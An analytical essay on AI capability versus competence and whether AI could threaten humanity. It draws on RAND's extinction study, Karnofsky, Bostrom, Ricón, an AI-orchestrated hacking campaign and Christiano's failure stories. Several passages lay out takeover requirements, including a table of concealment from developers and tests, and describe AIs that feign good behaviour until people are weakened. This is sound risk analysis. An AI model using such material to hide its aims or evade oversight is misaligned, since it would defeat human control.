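# Could an AI Be Capable Enough to Threaten Humanity but Not Competent Enough to Succeed?

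## What is the difference between capability and competence?

Some researchers fear that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill very large numbers of people or take control of humanity's future. This worry usually starts with what such systems can do, from breaking into computers to answering expert questions about viruses. But to cause harm on that scale, someone or something would also have to complete a long project despite equipment failures and human opposition. An AI might have the skills but be unable to complete such a project, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

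Two mathematical results from the summer of 2026 illustrate the puzzle on a small scale. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, had solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a polynomial map can be reversed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model had improved a longstanding bound in number theory concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

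In June, a handful of AI models spent six days organising a party as part of AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together for months. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* recounts the week in a summary written by another model, so details may be wrong. Of the more than 70 people who had said they would come, 15 turned up at a hired hall in San Francisco. But a human organiser signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, and found a print shop when the printer at home broke. Several times during the day, models did the same job twice. That night, one model answered its cue 69 seconds late and another fell silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one model confidently identified it as a utility knife, another as a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle.

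No single model both proved the theorem and mishandled the party. Fable 5 joined the party preparations midweek and did well, but Anthropic suspended access to it before the party began, after a US export control directive. Other models made the mistakes that night. To define the terms, though, it helps to imagine one system that did both.

### Four terms for one system

*Capability* means what an AI can do on a task at its best. Developers usually measure it with tests of single skills. A model can perform below its ability, so testers use *elicitation*, which means adding tools, rewording prompts or training the model further to bring out its full ability. The imagined system is very capable. Besides proving theorems, it can write a schedule, build a sign-up page and design a flyer, which covers many of the separate tasks in organizing a party.

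*Competence* means the ability to complete a plan in the real world by combining skills, staying on course and repairing errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an AI that could escape human control as one able to use several capabilities in combination and in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. The report has no separate word for this, and its glossary counts how competently a system performs a task as part of its capability. The distinction is still useful because a system can score highly on every part of an errand and still fail to finish it. The imagined system is moderately competent, since it gets its party but relies on a willing human for everything physical. A system working against people would have to deceive, pay or persuade someone to give it that kind of help.

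*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably an AI performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad a failure can get. (*Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the word more narrowly and treats robustness as a separate property.) On this account, a system can be highly capable but unreliable, or less capable but reliable within its limits. For example, four models rehearsed a short relay of lines without a fault two days before the party, but on the night one of them went silent partway through, even though it was still capable of the task.

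Reliability and competence overlap, but they are not the same. A worker who makes careless mistakes but checks everything can finish a long job, while a steady worker who cannot depart from routine may fail at the first surprise. An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. If it succeeds in only one run out of fifty, it is little use to a customer who needs it to work nearly every time, but someone worried about sabotage has to consider that one success.

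*Propensity* is what an AI tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference mathematically. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance that a system succeeds at a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, and rescales the result, so that success is most likely when the tendency lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Its example is a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are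 worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too timid takes the $10 and one that is too reckless goes for the $500, even if both can calculate these averages.

The coat hanger mistake was partly a failure of competence. The models saw poorly through the camera, which is a limit of capability, but they also answered when they could have said they couldn't tell. At other times they were too cautious. When a guest pressed one model about how generic the evening felt, it replied that the models had planned everything to avoid failing in front of people.

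Propensity also covers whether an AI would try to do harm at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as how often and why systems use abilities that undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues list it as one of three factors behind a loss of control, along with sufficient capability and a deployment that gives the system the access it needs. The competence question is how far an AI would get if it did try. Good results on one factor are weak evidence about the others. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly argues that the intelligence, reliability, tool use and disposition of AI agents need not improve together.

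### What an agent is, and why its skills are uneven

The party planners were *agents*. An agent is an AI model that is given tools and a goal and then acts over many steps with little human direction. The model by itself only turns input into output. Software called scaffolding connects it to tools such as a web browser, a chat channel or a command line, and runs it in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model receives the goal and the current situation and outputs an action, and the software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input.

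Memory is a problem for long-running agents because a model can take in only so much text at a time, and an agent that runs for days produces far more. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how agents in AI Village handle this. After 40 actions, an agent must stop and choose which facts and decisions to add to a memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it, and the next session starts from the summary. This process preserves conclusions better than the doubts and reasoning behind them, and a poor handover can lead an agent to repeat work. Consolidating memory can also delay an agent at a bad moment, as it did for the model that answered its cue 69 seconds late.

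People tend to develop many abilities together. Someone who can prove a new theorem has also had decades of practice at finding rooms and keeping appointments, helped by eyesight and a continuous memory. A model gets its abilities from its training data and from the rewards its developers use in training, which are plentiful for some skills and scarce for others. Mathematics and programming are full of *verifiable tasks*, whose success can be checked quickly and clearly, often by a program, so developers can reward a model for correct answers over and over. Organizing a party, by contrast, produces a single result after a long wait, and much of that result depends on whether other people choose to come. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting profile of abilities "jagged" and leave open how far progress will extend to areas where data is limited and performance is hard to assess.

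Length alone does not seem to defeat agents. Goldman (2026) reported in January that a swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor ran for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that, in the words of Cursor's chief executive, "kind of works". Software is easier for agents than a party because they can run the code and see at once whether it breaks. The profile also changes over time. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) reports that agents in the same experiment spent 33 days on a similar task a year before the San Francisco evening. They got lost in searches for a venue and invented an email list of 93 people, a more serious fault than missing a cue, but still ended up with about 25 guests in a park.

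### What "capable enough to threaten humanity" can mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and people who argue about it are often using different ones.

Capability can mean that an AI has dangerous knowledge or skills. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The AI would not have to carry out a plan itself, since a person could supply the competence.

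It can also mean that an AI could do great damage by its own actions, whether or not it could benefit from the damage or survive the response. Or it can mean that an AI could succeed at *takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot regain it.

If "capable enough to threaten humanity" means able to succeed at takeover, then an AI cannot be capable enough but not competent enough, because the phrase already includes the competence. If it means having dangerous skills or being able to do great damage, the answer depends on evidence. The same distinction matters for what might be called the *inability argument*, that an AI is safe because it lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. A convincing case that a system could not take over the world may not show that it could not wreck a hospital network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety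 Research Priorities* judged in August 2026 that current abilities were still too weak for a loss of control, but it relied on Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025 and is therefore old for a field moving this fast.

The possible outcomes also need separating. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, use "catastrophic" both for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. That is reasonable in a survey of the arguments, but these outcomes differ greatly in what it would take to cause them.

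A mass-casualty catastrophe has to happen only once, and the AI that causes it need not stay hidden afterwards, keep anything running, or have any use for the result. A takeover has to last even as people try to reverse it. A failed attempt could also serve as a *warning shot*, a limited harmful act that alerts people to a larger danger, and the next attempt would be harder if people responded. However, a takeover need not kill anyone, and it might not take much brilliance. Bales and colleagues point out that AI systems could gain power through numbers, since software is easy to copy, or by being given it, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones.

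To cause human extinction, a disaster would have to kill not just most people but every group that could survive and rebuild. This could happen without a takeover, if something killed everyone without anyone or anything being in control, and an AI that did take over might leave people alive. To outlast humanity, an AI would also need power stations and chip factories to keep working without people to run them.

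### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes several of these outcomes. One premise of his argument concerns AI systems that seek power with large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage. Another is that this power-seeking scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. A third is that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He also sets three conditions for the kind of system worth worrying about.

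*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. *Agentic planning* means that it uses models of the world to plan how to reach its objectives, and acts on those plans. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent reasonably accurately the consequences of gaining and keeping power over people. As a rough test, the system should be able to predict about as well as a human what would happen if, for example, it tried to stop people from turning it off.

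Advanced capability is mostly capability in the sense used above, although some of the tasks on the list also require competence. Nobody could fully automate military strategy with a system that can't stay on task for more than a day. The other two conditions concern competence more directly, but they set a low bar for it. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an agentic planner, even though it can only play Go. It lacks strategic awareness because it models nothing beyond the game. A system could also understand why power is useful and still fail every time it tried to gain power. Carlsmith says he errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening.

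In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith revised the list and added a condition closer to the present question, "adequate execution coherence". The plan an AI chooses now must actually get executed, instead of giving way later to other priorities. This excludes a system that abandons its plan, but not obviously one that sticks to its plan and fails because a supplier closes or a password changes. Carlsmith observes that developers are already trying to build systems that meet this condition, since an assistant would have to meet it to finish a week-long coding project or run a company. If that is right, companies have a strong commercial reason to remove whatever protection incompetence gives.

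Competence in the fuller sense rests on three abilities. The first is modelling the world. A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions will lead to, and agents that could not see the room had a poor one. The second is planning, which means choosing steps, putting them in order and sticking to them over days. Researchers often measure how far this ability reaches by an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. (Carlsmith uses the same phrase for how far into the future an AI's goals extend.) The third is *error recovery*, which means noticing that a step has gone wrong and repairing it or changing the plan. The San Francisco agents showed some of this ability. One caught a wrong street number before it reached every flyer, and another covered with a joke when a fellow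 agent went silent on stage, but they left the broken printer to the human.

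## What would a plan against humanity demand of an AI?

In September 2026, after AI researchers said publicly that the technology had some chance of killing off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorted experts' fears into two groups, those in which people use a very powerful AI as a weapon and those in which people lose control of it. A human attacker can make up for many of an AI's weaknesses, but an AI acting alone against everyone would have to devise and carry out a plan itself. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, have tried to work out what the most extreme plan of this kind would require.

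### RAND's three routes to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and gases that heat the climate. Vermeer (2025) explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction, and that the team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

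The RAND team found nuclear war to be the least likely route to extinction. Vermeer expects some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and the fires would put up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team found "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction.

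They were less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves and kill them some other way, while the people who kept its power supply running were dying too. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely way for humanity to end, and could not rule it out.

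The third route uses industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. This scenario is the strongest challenge to the study's hypothesis. The study calls it a true extinction threat and a potential falsification, but finds it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

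The team drew four requirements from these cases. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough. It would also have to keep working without human maintainers, because the effort to cause extinction would have to continue after society began to collapse. Vermeer concludes that an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements.

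Whether an AI has the objective depends on its propensities, while the other three requirements depend on its competence and what it has access to. Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. For example, manufacturing enough of a restricted chemical to heat the planet, and hiding it from international monitors, would have to be deliberate. However, this claim covers only extinction by three particular routes, and a smaller catastrophe might not need a plan.

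The fourth requirement looks weaker than the others for the gases. If they last for centuries, an AI that had already released enough of them might not need to outlive its human maintainers. The study also notes that an attacker could combine methods, so a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if other weapons then struck the survivors. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

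Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He points out that developers are already trying to make systems more autonomous and have seen some of them scheme and deceive. He still opposes shutting AI development down, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases, watch for pandemics and fund safety research, all of which would also help against other dangers.

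### Taking control before killing anyone

Critics of the study reply that an AI that wanted everyone dead could take control first. Once nobody could stop it, it could kill people by any method and take as long as it liked. Conquerors seldom kill a whole population in order to rule it. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly 9 million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered.

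If this is right, RAND's arithmetic about survivors is little help in judging the danger of a takeover. The reply also weakens the fourth requirement. An AI that ruled people could make them run its power stations until it had machines to replace them, so it would be in a much better position than one trying to keep its servers running during a plague. It might not even need to aim for extinction, since people could die as a side effect of whatever it did with the planet afterwards.

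But Rotterdam is a poor guide to what it takes to control a country. The German army had already invaded, and Germany could threaten to bomb another city and send soldiers to occupy the country. The occupiers then depended on Dutch officials to run the administration, and they lost the country within five years. An AI would need some equivalent of that army before a thousand deaths could make a government give in. To get one, it would have to gain control of physical systems and keep its preparations secret, which are RAND's second and third requirements.

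So the reply answers RAND on how many people an AI would have to kill at the start, but not on how it would get into a position to threaten them. It also makes the plan longer, because an AI that took its time killing people would have to stay in power throughout, against people with every reason to get rid of it. RAND set out to study only extinction, so its findings are no reason to feel reassured about takeover.

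### Ordinary skill in very large numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems with roughly human skill could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, whereas many accounts of takeover assume abilities far beyond any person's. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains a single system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely at a computer.

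His argument depends on the difference in cost between training a model and running it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a sense of the gap: developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, but each running instance needs only a few dozen. Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecasting framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives

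$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds of running time.}$$

A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work. The computing power that created the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took three months instead of a year, the hardware must have been four times as fast, and it could run four times as many copies at once. Karnofsky compares the 300 million copies to more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research that lets each machine run more of them.

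People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs, but doubts it would stop them. They could look for what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies, recruited with money, promises or threats, might buy the property for them. Or the AIs might stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

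In *Set Sail For Fail?* (Ricón, 2022), the science and technology writer José Luis Ricón challenged the estimated number of copies, pointing out that a chip must hold a model in memory as well as do its arithmetic. He uses the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that he assumes was trained on 1,024 chips. Those chips could do the arithmetic for about 100,000 copies, each producing one fragment of text per second. But each copy needs 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip held at most 32, so only about 90 copies would fit.

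That objection now looks too strong, because many agents can share one stored copy of a model, and each then needs extra memory only for its own work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based partly on the supply of memory, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. This estimate covers far more hardware than Karnofsky's, which counted only a single developer's, but his figure of hundreds of millions no longer looks unrealistic for the 2030s.

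It is easier to count AI agents than to judge how useful each one is. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, compared how much text AIs process in a day with how much a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. They found that OpenAI had the computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Karnofsky's argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI copies can do every remote job.

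In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model, each better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser would make of 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection, estimates a similar quantity of labour, with a leading company using 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027.

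Amodei thinks his imagined country of AIs would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to try. He considers its lack of a body the best counterargument. He answers that it could take over existing robots or design new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He is much less sure that it would choose to try. He thinks predictions that AI will inevitably seek power rest on hidden assumptions, including that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal.

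Amodei and Karnofsky show that a takeover might not require intelligence beyond anything human. But both assume the AIs are competent from the start, so they do not show that large numbers of AIs can make up for a lack of competence. Amodei's definition includes working alone for days or weeks as a smart employee would, and Karnofsky begins with AIs that can do everything a remote worker can and are already coordinating with one another.

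If the copies are less competent than that, having many of them still helps a great deal with some tasks. An attacker who makes a million attempts to find a hole in a piece of software needs only one to succeed, and can tell at once when it has. Numbers help less with a mistake that every copy tends to make, since a thousand copies of a model that misjudges people may misjudge the same person in the same way. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world may also hold his geniuses back, however fast they think. Concrete, for example, would take just as long to set. Someone also has to divide up the work. A manager who suddenly received a million capable new employees would struggle to keep them from duplicating or undoing one another's work, and whether large teams of AI agents can manage themselves needs to be tested by experiment.

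### Using one skill to gain the others

Perhaps an AI would not need to start with every ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them as follows:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind
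- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons or surveillance
- economic productivity, for paying for all of this

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack every human might still not meet this standard if people had good AI systems defending their computers.

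But he argues that an AI with only some of these powers could obtain others. An AI extremely good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a reader extends the idea to the rest of the list. A master manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and a master hacker could steal the money to hire them.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and gains the abilities it lacked. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it settles on a robust long-term plan. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

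Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubts that more intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such dominance. He asks whether a superintelligent machine might compare to people more as an elephant does to a mouse than as a person does to a mouse.

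Exchanging one skill for another also takes skill. Suppose an AI is a brilliant hacker and a poor planner. To turn stolen money into better planning, it must move the money without anyone tracing it, choose people or software that are good at planning, and recognise good advice. That is a fairly long project, and it calls for some of the judgment the AI was trying to acquire. Intelligence amplification seems to be the exception, since a system that can reliably make itself better at anything could start with its own weaknesses. However, it would have to know what they were and be able to test whether it had fixed them.

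An AI's opponents would also react. Another reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it made trillions of dollars, which its owners could use to gain power elsewhere. Someone replied that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance. Governments might not act so firmly, but the exchange shows how a narrow superpower might lose its value once people noticed it.

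### A second target to hit

Sceptics have generalised this kind of doubt into an argument known as the bullseye framework. People who fear AI often picture all possible AI systems as points on a board, with safe goals as a small target that developers will probably miss. The framework adds a second board, where the small target is the ability to defeat all of humanity. Most possible minds, including the 8 billion human ones, miss that target too.

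The two boards give four outcomes. An AI that neither wants to conquer the world nor could do so is a flawed tool, which may still hurt people by accident or in the wrong hands. One that could conquer the world but doesn't want to is a powerful friend. One that wants to and can brings extinction or enslavement. One that wants to but can't gives humanity a warning shot if it tries.

The sceptical case is that nearly all dangerous AI systems will be of this last kind, at least early on. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so we should expect both in an advanced AI. Developers will remove the flaws that interfere with its job, but other flaws can survive, much as the chess champion Bobby Fischer held wild conspiracy theories without playing any worse. Developers won't intend an AI to conquer the planet, so they won't have found and fixed the flaws that would hinder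 such an attempt.

The analogy with chess may be the weakest part of this argument. An AI that could run a company, which Carlsmith expects developers to aim for, would have had many of the flaws that could hinder a takeover trained out of it, even if nobody intended to make a takeover easier. Sceptics can answer that the best generalist rarely beats the best specialists, and that a rebel AI would face specialist AIs as well as people. How much those specialist AIs would help people depends on who controls them and whether they would side with the rebel.

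Timing is also in dispute, because an AI that can't win today may have a more capable successor next year that can. According to the framework, each failed rebellion leads to better monitoring and more safety research. In one of its illustrations, which uses invented odds, the chance that a new AI can dominate the world stays at one in a billion because closer scrutiny cancels out the growth in computing power. The whole argument depends on that cancellation, which nothing guarantees. An AI's abilities might grow faster than institutions can respond, especially if the AI waits and no failed rebellion alarms anyone.

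### Why so few plans have details

Arguments like these would be easier to settle if people wrote down what an AI would do. In 2022, Ricón complained that the AI safety community had written a great deal about why an AI might have dangerous goals, but little about how it would win. The scenarios writers did offer often relied on self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or an ability to talk anyone into anything. Many readers find these implausible and don't consider the argument further. More detailed scenarios have appeared since, including AI 2027.

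Ricón suspects that accounts of how an AI would defeat humanity are vague partly because of "Vingean uncertainty", named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Someone who plays Go against AlphaGo can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, we might be sure that a very intelligent AI would defeat us and have no idea how. Ricón accepts this as a reason for caution, but not as a reason to stop thinking about the question. People know the laws of physics fairly well, and can guess that an AI would begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet, and would later need human workers or robots. There may also be a simpler reason for the vagueness, since a really good plan would be dangerous to publish.

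Ricón leaves out the capabilities that sound like science fiction (nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion) and assumes only that the AI has great speed, perfect memory and superior strategic planning. He compares it to Google's staff if they could share thoughts directly and think 100 times faster than normal. He believes that this would be enough to threaten humanity's existence, given time. But he assumes superior planning from the start, so his argument gives people who doubt that an AI would plan well no reason to become more or less worried.

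His approach makes the weak points of a plan easier to see. For example, a very large model can run well only on powerful hardware, so securing the biggest data centres might protect most of the places it could escape to. Reviewers of his essay thought he was too optimistic about this, since software can spread a model across distant machines and engineers can shrink it. Engineers could at least investigate this disagreement.

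The table below applies the same approach to RAND's list, breaking each of the four requirements into the abilities and resources needed to meet it. A fifth row covers an AI that takes control before it harms anyone.

| Requirement | World model | Planning | Error recovery | Concealment | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of causing extinction | Understand what would count as success | Keep the same aim throughout the plan | Notice if retraining or copying has changed the aim | Hide the aim from developers and their tests | None at this stage |
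| Control of key physical systems | Predict how factories, laboratories or weapons will respond | Arrange access, supplies and production in the right order | Work around broken machines, locked accounts and late deliveries | Make orders and shipments look like normal business | Robots, or people willing to do the work |
| Persuading people and avoiding detection | Predict what particular people will believe and do | Keep many false stories consistent for months or years | Win back a suspicious helper, or manage without them | Needed constantly, since one informer could expose the plan | Money or goods to pay helpers |
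| Survival without human support | Know what power stations, data centres and chip factories depend on | Have replacements for people ready before they are gone | Repair breakdowns that nobody has seen before | Needed while building the replacements, much less afterwards | Energy, spare parts and robots that can maintain one another |
| Holding on to control | Foresee resistance and how people will organise it | Continue with no end date | Recover from revolts, sabotage and rival AIs | Less important once the takeover is public | Weapons, or people who will enforce its orders |

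## Could AI cause a catastrophe without a competent plan of its own?

Those requirements apply to an AI that acts alone against everyone. Many of them disappear if people do the planning, or if the harm happens without anyone planning it. An attacker who plans badly can also kill people before the attack fails. The possible scale of harm varies greatly across these three cases, and all of them still require some competence.

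### When people supply the judgment

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

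Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At peak times it carried out several actions per second, and it kept track of operations that lasted for days. The hackers chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

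The model also made mistakes that could have ruined the attack if it had been working alone. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as critical were public information. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

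The AI's unreliability was not much of an obstacle to this group, because people can quickly check a stolen password by trying to log in. A few minutes of checking could therefore make up for many mistakes. Checking would be less useful to a group that wanted help with a biological weapon, since exposing one invented result might take weeks of laboratory work. Novices also benefit least from the AI's help, because they may build the rest of the project on a wrong answer that an expert might spot at a glance.

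The hackers also misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so the campaign did not require the AI to have a propensity to cause harm. That propensity is one of three factors behind a loss of control, along with ability and access, and the hackers supplied the access themselves.

That campaign is now more than a year old, and many more groups have since begun to use AI agents. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks of this kind. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes the NCSC as more worried about the attacks' speed than their ingenuity. The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker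 could not already get.

Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects ranged from outages to compromised systems. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes.

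The NCSC also said that the agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Ten days earlier, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had similarly called the weaknesses well understood in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), but warned that the volume of attacks could overwhelm organisations that lack discipline.

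It is unclear how long this reassurance will last. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. A week later it reported "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. Johnson, however, reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that feeds fires. Organisations that survive may have repaired weaknesses they had ignored for decades.

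None of these attacks was a catastrophe in the sense used here. But people who wanted mass deaths could use an AI in the same way, and the AI would not need to stay on task for months, understand its own situation or conceal anything from its users. It would only need to do each part of the work well enough for someone else to combine the parts. A small group of people might also use AI to seize a country. That would be a human takeover, but it could become an AI takeover if the group later lost control of the AI. Extinction is less likely to happen this way, because the people in charge would have to want everyone dead, including themselves, and would still face the practical difficulties that RAND found.

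### When nobody plans the outcome

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the usual picture of a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise is probably wrong. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control of the future after AI has spread through the economy. He calls the first "going out with a whimper".

It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But if they want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't work, because no quick result tells them whether they succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between what society can measure and what it wants.

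People will try to use proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A city might judge its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. An AI that is very good at improving those figures could begin by preventing crime and end up suppressing complaints and hiding police failures. Companies could increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would still own the companies, but their AI advisers might only be persuading them that their money was having an effect.

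For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the world grew more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also learn by trial and error against some measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

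No AI in this story needs a plan against humanity. Each one does its job as somebody has defined it, and the harm comes from all of them together. The story gives little detail, but its first step already happens without AI, as when schools teach to the test or hospitals manage their waiting lists to meet a target. It is uncertain whether people would lose the ability to correct the problem.

In the second story, "going out with a bang", the AIs act more on goals of their own. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. Developers might therefore end up with many such systems without choosing to, and tests for good behaviour would reward the ones best at appearing well behaved. These AIs would cooperate until a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack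 left people too weak to recover. Then one automated system after another would stop doing what people wanted.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce AIs like this. He also gives a reason for hope. Developers improve systems gradually, so an AI might settle on roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. This second story still requires competent AIs. They need no leader or common plan, but most other requirements for a takeover remain. Each AI must understand the world well, recognise when good behaviour no longer benefits it, and be able to hold on to power afterwards.

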